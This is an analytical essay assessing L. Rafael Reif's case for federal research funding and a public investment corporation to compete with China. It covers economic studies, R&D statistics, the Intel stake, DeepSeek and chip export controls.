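The economist Mariana Mazzucato, who favors an active state, complains that taxpayers absorbed Solyndra's loss but received only repayment and interest from Tesla, whose shareholders kept the enormous gain. Reif suggests that his proposed corporation might support itself from a few big successes. It would therefore need to own shares in the companies it helps.

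### War, vaccines and the problem of chosen cases

Reif also cites federal responses to emergencies. When Japan cut off America's natural rubber in the Second World War, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created during the Depression, set up a synthetic rubber industry. By Reif's account, it persuaded rubber, oil and chemical companies to pool their patents and findings. He credits Operation Warp Speed, a federal program launched in 2020, with the rapid development and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines.

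In both cases, government helped create production quickly, but officials knew exactly what they needed and knew that someone would use every tire and every early dose. Pfizer took no American development money for its vaccine and relied on a $1.95 billion federal order, which is good evidence for purchase commitments. Reif's corporation would have a harder task because it would have to decide in peacetime which products the country will need in 15 years, with no guarantee that customers would want them.

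A larger problem is that Reif picked the cases. A123, Commonwealth and Sublime all have ties to MIT, and the programs from before his time are famous because they succeeded. Histories like these can show that public finance sometimes works and how it goes wrong, but not how often it works or what the same companies would have done without it. A researcher would need to compare them with similar companies that did not get the money.

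In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell compared small companies that ranked just high enough to win Energy Department research grants with those that just missed. An initial grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, apparently by paying for a prototype. Follow-up grants of about $1 million did much less. These results support the earliest part of Reif's plan but provide little evidence about loans for factories, where most of the money would go.

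### Would an independent board help?

Reif concedes that China's version of patient capital has serious faults. Much of it flows through government guidance funds, which invest public and private money in industries the state favors. Reif says Chinese leaders care more about dominating markets than earning returns, so local governments often support companies indiscriminately. The companies then overproduce and drive prices down. The best private fund managers also avoid state money because they fear political interference. Reif believes China's overall investment has more than made up for these faults so far, but he does not try to measure them.

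A single national corporation would not duplicate projects the way competing Chinese provinces do. It could also insist that private investors risk their own money alongside it. The economist Josh Lerner recommended such matching in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009), a history of public efforts to promote start-ups. Lerner judged most of those efforts failures.

However, no board can stop Chinese overproduction from hurting the companies the board supports. Cheap Chinese solar panels helped ruin Solyndra. Reif's 2023 rule would require an American company to eventually survive without public support, even against rivals that sell below cost. The 2026 version has no such rule, so the corporation could end up subsidizing American companies for as long as Beijing subsidizes their rivals. Tariffs might protect these companies, but Reif opposes them because he thinks they reduce innovation in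 the long run.

In August 2025, the Trump administration acquired about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which the company had already won in grants. Reif also objects that state ownership rewards political connections and that a government that both regulates and owns a company has a conflict of interest. Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit support his objection. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned that refusal "will have consequences", and Intel's directors approved terms they considered unattractive. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won improvements. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rejection will have consequences'* that a judge will hear the case on December 10.

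The government has made money on paper. Its Intel shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute still calls the purchase a costly mistake. He warned in Fortune (2025) that companies might buy inferior Intel chips to please Trump, in which case some of the profit would come from political pressure. Critics on the left object that the government has too little control. The LPE Project points out that the government must vote with Intel's management on almost everything.

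Small stakes in start-ups that an independent board selects would differ from a share of Intel that officials demanded, because the corporation could not threaten companies with regulation. But Reif makes this difference less clear by also asking the corporation to help its companies through regulatory obstacles.

The board's independence is now also in legal doubt. Almost three months after Reif's essay, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not stop the president from firing the heads of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, and a body that only lends and invests might also be exempt, but Reif can no longer assume that fixed terms would protect his board's members from being fired. A president who controlled the board could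 use it to favor allies. In 2026 the Energy Department told a court that it had canceled $7.6 billion in clean-energy grants solely because of the politics of the recipients' states, according to Walton (2026) in *Trump's 'vindictive' use of energy, other grants sparks backlash*.

Congress can also disable such a body by failing to act. Reif's model is the Export-Import Bank, a government corporation that finances American exports. From 2015 to 2019, the bank had too few confirmed directors to approve any deal above $10 million. Upfront funding would be harder to take away than annual grants, but Congress would first have to provide it. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized the NSF to help launch more organizations like The Engine, but as of May 2025, according to Reif, Congress had not funded the effort.

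## What statistics and economic studies show about his claims

Reif's Foreign Affairs essays of 2025 and 2026 contain most of the numbers behind his case. He uses international comparisons to argue that China is overtaking the United States in science, and economic studies to argue that public research funding pays off at home. The comparisons are mostly accurate, but they measure money, papers and people, and a country can do well in all three without making the best products.

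### Money, papers and people

The table combines figures that Reif cites with others from *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (National Science Board, 2026), an official report on American science, and from Agarwal's summary of that report, *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* (2026). Dollar amounts use purchasing power parity, which converts a currency according to what it buys at home.

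| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research in university and government laboratories, 2023 | $78 billion | $57 billion |
| All R&D, 2024 | $1.009 trillion | $1.028 trillion |
| R&D as a share of GDP, 2024 | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Universities in the Nature Index top ten, 2025 | 1 | 9 |
| Science and engineering doctorates | 45,000 (2023) | 53,000 (2022) |
| The same per million people | about 134 | about 38 |

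Reif took the first pair of figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects economic statistics. The figures leave out research inside companies. According to NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*, businesses paid for 35 percent of American basic research in 2023, up from 21 percent in 2012. Counting company research would probably widen the American lead. Purchasing power parity may also overstate China's spending. It is a fair way to compare salaries, but a Beijing laboratory that buys a microscope abroad pays the world price.

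China is closing the gap quickly. Reif wrote that its spending of this kind nearly quadrupled between 2013 and 2023, or just under 15 percent growth a year. If that rate continued, China's spending would rise from $57 billion in 2023 to about $75 billion in 2025 and $86 billion in 2026. It would pass the American total of $78 billion a little over two years after 2023 if American spending stayed flat. If Chinese growth slowed to 11 percent, this would take about three years, and any American growth would delay it further.

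Newer data suggest that both countries' budgets are moving in the direction Reif fears. China's draft budget for 2026 raises central government spending on basic research by 16.3 percent. The OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026) reports that the US government's R&D budget fell by 7.9 percent in 2025. But total American R&D, most of it by companies, grew by 3.4 percent after inflation in 2024, according to OECD figures.

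Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026) projects total government R&D spending, a broader measure than Reif's. China spent $133 billion in 2023 and the United States $155 billion. Robert Conn of the University of California, San Diego, expects China to move ahead in 2028 or 2029. If each country's spending kept growing at its rate over the previous decade, China would overtake the United States around the end of 2026, so Conn seems to allow for slower growth in China.

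Reif's evidence on research quality comes from the Nature Index, which counts articles in selected natural-science and health-science journals. In 2016, five of its top ten universities were American and one was Chinese. By 2024, two were American and eight were Chinese, and in 2025 Harvard was the only American university in the top ten, as Reif said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Higher Education Webinar* (2025). The 2026 index has 21 Chinese universities in its top 25, according to Atkinson (2026), in *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*. But counting articles favors large universities, and a high rank does not show that anyone has used the results.

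Reif also cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China led high-quality research in 66 of 74 strategic technologies in 2025. The institute looks at the most-cited 10% of papers on each technology, which is a better sign of quality than counting all papers but misses research that companies keep secret, as they often do in AI and chips. Its 2024 update already ranked China first in research on advanced chip design and fabrication, but China still cannot make the most advanced chips.

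The two countries are closer on other measures of influence. Agarwal reports that American authors still produce a disproportionate share of the world's most-cited articles. In a Stanford count of highly cited AI publications, the United States had 46 and China 41, even though China published more than twice as many AI papers overall. But Atkinson says that China's share of highly cited researchers rose from 4 to 20 percent between 2014 and 2025, while the American share fell from 53 to 37 percent.

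China awards more science and engineering doctorates than the United States, but the United States awards over three times as many per person, so it does not neglect advanced training. Reif is still right to emphasize the total, because a discovery can benefit a whole country whatever its population. International students earned 38 percent of the American doctorates. Without them, the United States would have awarded about 28,000, little more than half as many as China.

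The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* reports that 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. This seems to conflict with an analysis by The Economist that Reif cites. It found that among researchers at the leading AI conference who had earned their first degrees in China, the share working in China rose from a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025.

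The two findings are compatible if researchers who had already settled in America mostly stayed while newer ones more often built careers in China. Atkinson cites a study that supports this reading. It found that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers studying in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. So far, "brain drain" describes a shrinking inflow better than a mass departure. Reif cites CNN's figure of at least 85 American-based researchers who have joined Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, which is a small number, though some of them are very distinguished.

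### What the economic studies found

The most important study behind Reif's claims is *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens. They asked whether federal research money makes businesses more productive, meaning that they get more output from the same labor and capital. This is hard to establish because Congress may spend more on research when the economy is already doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore searched the postwar appropriations of five agencies for major changes in research funding that economic conditions did not explain. They then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

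Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when nondefense research funding rose, productivity also rose, but slowly, with the clearest effect after 8 to 15 years. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they estimate that nondefense government research accounts for at least a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War, as Reif says, and that it has earned a return of 140 to 210 percent. The 2023 version, which Reif cites, gave a wider range, 150 to 300 percent.

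This high return comes from a short calculation. The paper treats past research as a stock of capital, like roads. The nondefense stock has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP. In an economy that produces $10 trillion a year, that is $390 billion, so enlarging the stock by 1 percent costs $3.9 billion. The authors estimate that this raises output by about 0.06 percent, or $6 billion a year. Dividing $6 billion by $3.9 billion gives a return of about 154 percent.

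These results help answer Matt Ridley's argument that private money would replace public money. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that companies spent slightly more on research after government funding rose. But the study does not isolate the university science that Reif wants to fund. Most of the additional dollars went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health. The results for defense research were inconclusive, which is awkward for Reif because two of his favorite examples, wartime radar and DARPA, are military. The long delay also matters for his 2018 forecast, because even if Congress had acted at once, much of the benefit would have arrived after 2028.

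Reif also claims that government research has earned a far greater return than private R&D. Later work by the same economists, Fieldhouse and Mertens, does not support this. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* estimates returns broadly similar to existing estimates for private R&D that include the benefits to other companies. It also calculates that fully funding the research increases in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more. That would be a large gain for the money but would not transform the competition with China.

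Reif also cites two studies of start-ups. In *More than an Ivory Tower*, Tartari and Stern (2021) combined business registrations from 34 states between 1988 and 2012 with data on federal money for nearby universities and national laboratories. They scored each new company on how likely it looked to grow. When a university won more federal research money, its neighborhood produced more promising companies, with about one additional success for every $1.56 million. Success meant that within six years the company went public or was sold for more than $10 million. Research money for national laboratories had no such effect.

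This is better evidence for Reif's "home-court advantage" than the single example of Kendall Square. But some of the companies might otherwise have started in another American town, so the national gain may be smaller than the local one. Stern is also a professor at MIT, although his coauthor works in Copenhagen.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, followed researchers at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and compared those whose narrow field suddenly lost at least 40 percent of its federal funding with those whose field did not. Reif correctly reports that researchers hit by large cuts were 80 percent less likely to launch a high-tech start-up, but such start-ups are rare. In an average year, about 23 in 10,000 researchers were involved in one, and the cuts lowered that number by 18. The estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about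 3 in 10,000 to a fall of about 33, and the upper end is impossible because it exceeds the average of 23.

The same study also found effects that Reif doesn't mention. Researchers who lost federal money published about 15 percent less but became roughly twice as likely to patent an invention. Companies had replaced part of the lost funding, and they more often ended up owning the patents, which other inventors cited less. Federal money therefore seems to affect who controls university research as well as how much of it there is. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, a later review by Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, concludes that research has proven the economic benefits of university science on average but hasn't explained as well why it succeeds in one place and fails in another.

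### Do the benefits stay in the United States?

None of these studies measures what China gains from American research. If a discovery adds $2 billion each to the American and Chinese economies, it is an excellent investment for Americans but does not increase their lead. Reif needs to show that the United States gains more from American research than its rivals do.

Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank ITIF, thinks the opposite is true of basic research. In July 2026, he told a Senate subcommittee that most of the benefits of basic research go to other nations, while a country keeps more of the benefits of applied research. In his view, China exploits this by reading American journals, attending American conferences and sending students to American universities. Atkinson wants the federal government to shift money toward applied research and engineering, prioritize strategically important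 industries, and limit Chinese access to American laboratories.

His objection is serious, but China's behavior is evidence against part of it. If American papers were enough, Beijing would have had little reason to quadruple its spending on basic research. Reif says Chinese leaders identified the country's weakness in basic science as an obstacle to innovation at home. A country needs its own experts to understand and apply foreign discoveries quickly, and basic research trains them. As China publishes more of the world's best papers, Americans can also borrow more from China, provided they have enough scientists to use the research.

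Atkinson's argument is therefore more a reason to change Reif's plan than to reject it. Knowledge spreads easily but people and factories move less, so the case for gaining an advantage over China through research funding is strongest where the money trains scientists who stay and creates companies that manufacture nearby. Reif wants both, though his studies of productivity do not show how much of either the funding would produce.

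### DeepSeek and export controls

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. In May, Reif wrote that the company had succeeded without the enormous number of high-end chips that experts thought necessary. He concluded that tariffs, investment curbs and export controls were "ultimately futile", because China would "sooner or later" invent its way around them. He repeated the claim in July, using the word "ineffective".

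DeepSeek still relied on American chips, however. It trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report from December 2024. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, slowing the connections between chips to comply with the first American export controls of October 2022. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China a year later. Because Chinese companies could at first buy these powerful chips legally, DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the early rules had a gap than that strict rules cannot work.

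DeepSeek wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, which made up for much of the effect of their slower connection. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on a better chip for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. This supports Reif's view that restrictions can push a capable rival to become more efficient.

But DeepSeek's managers thought the controls held the company back. In July 2024, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips. In a December 2025 paper on a later model, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had used less computing power to train it. More efficient software did not remove the disadvantage, since American companies can also use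 efficient methods and run them on more chips.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, defends them in *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay published a month after Reif's. He argues for strict limits on a small number of sensitive technologies. He does not describe the controls as a delay, but his argument holds even if they only delay China. He expects a lead in AI to speed up progress in almost every other field, so an advantage of a few years could be very valuable. Critics say the controls backfired by driving China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had already made this a top priority, and Made in China 2025 supports his point. However, he is defending his own policy, and he does not estimate how long it has delayed China.

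Reif's remarks in 2026 fit Sullivan's case better than the case he made himself in 2025. In his April essay, he wrote that China had not managed to make leading-edge chips for training the most advanced AI models. He then said in NPR's *Former MIT president says the US is losing the innovation race* (2026) that the United States is very strong at designing AI systems and chips but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips and on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. He called this partnership "a formula we have to maintain", while China is trying to do everything itself.

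The same partnership also makes export controls possible, though Reif was not discussing them. Only a few companies in allied countries know how to build certain machines, so China cannot easily replace them and Washington cannot enforce the controls alone. The political scientist Andrew Kennedy reaches a more moderate conclusion than Reif did in 2025. In *America's Advantages* (2025), Kennedy calls technology controls important but notes that companies evade them and that their effects vary, which makes investment at home all the more necessary. Sullivan agrees about investment and wants federal R&D spending to return to the high levels of the 1960s.

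### The 2018 forecast in late 2026

Reif's forecast of Chinese leadership does not fall due until about 2028 to 2030, and its accuracy so far depends on the field.

The prediction has largely come true ahead of schedule in electric vehicles. The Chinese carmaker BYD passed Tesla in quarterly sales of battery-powered cars at the end of 2024, and Reif argues that BYD is also more inventive than Tesla. In 2025, Ford's chief executive called the Chinese industry "the most humbling thing I have ever seen", praising its technology, costs and quality.

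China's lead in batteries is larger still. According to Sullivan, China makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and has about three-quarters of the capacity to make cells. He writes that China captured the supply chain first and then moved ahead in battery innovation. That order counts against Reif's claim that the best innovation generally occurs where the best science occurs, but it supports his argument that countries lose ideas when they lose factories.

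The forecast has not come true in chips. China has the world's largest capacity to make the older kinds of chips used in cars and ordinary electronics, but the United States and its allies remain ahead in the most advanced ones. Atkinson also lists semiconductors among the industries in which China lags. He assesses ten industries and puts China level or ahead in innovation in only two, nuclear power and electric vehicles with batteries. It is close behind in four, including AI and quantum computing, and further behind in the other four. China does much better in production, where it leads in seven of ten advanced industries on a somewhat different list.

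The United States still has a narrow lead in AI models. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. A Reagan Institute report that the AAU summarizes also puts the United States ahead in notable AI models and quantum computing, but finds that China is adopting AI faster. If Sullivan is right that countries gain most from new technology by using it widely, China could benefit more from AI even while American companies build better models.
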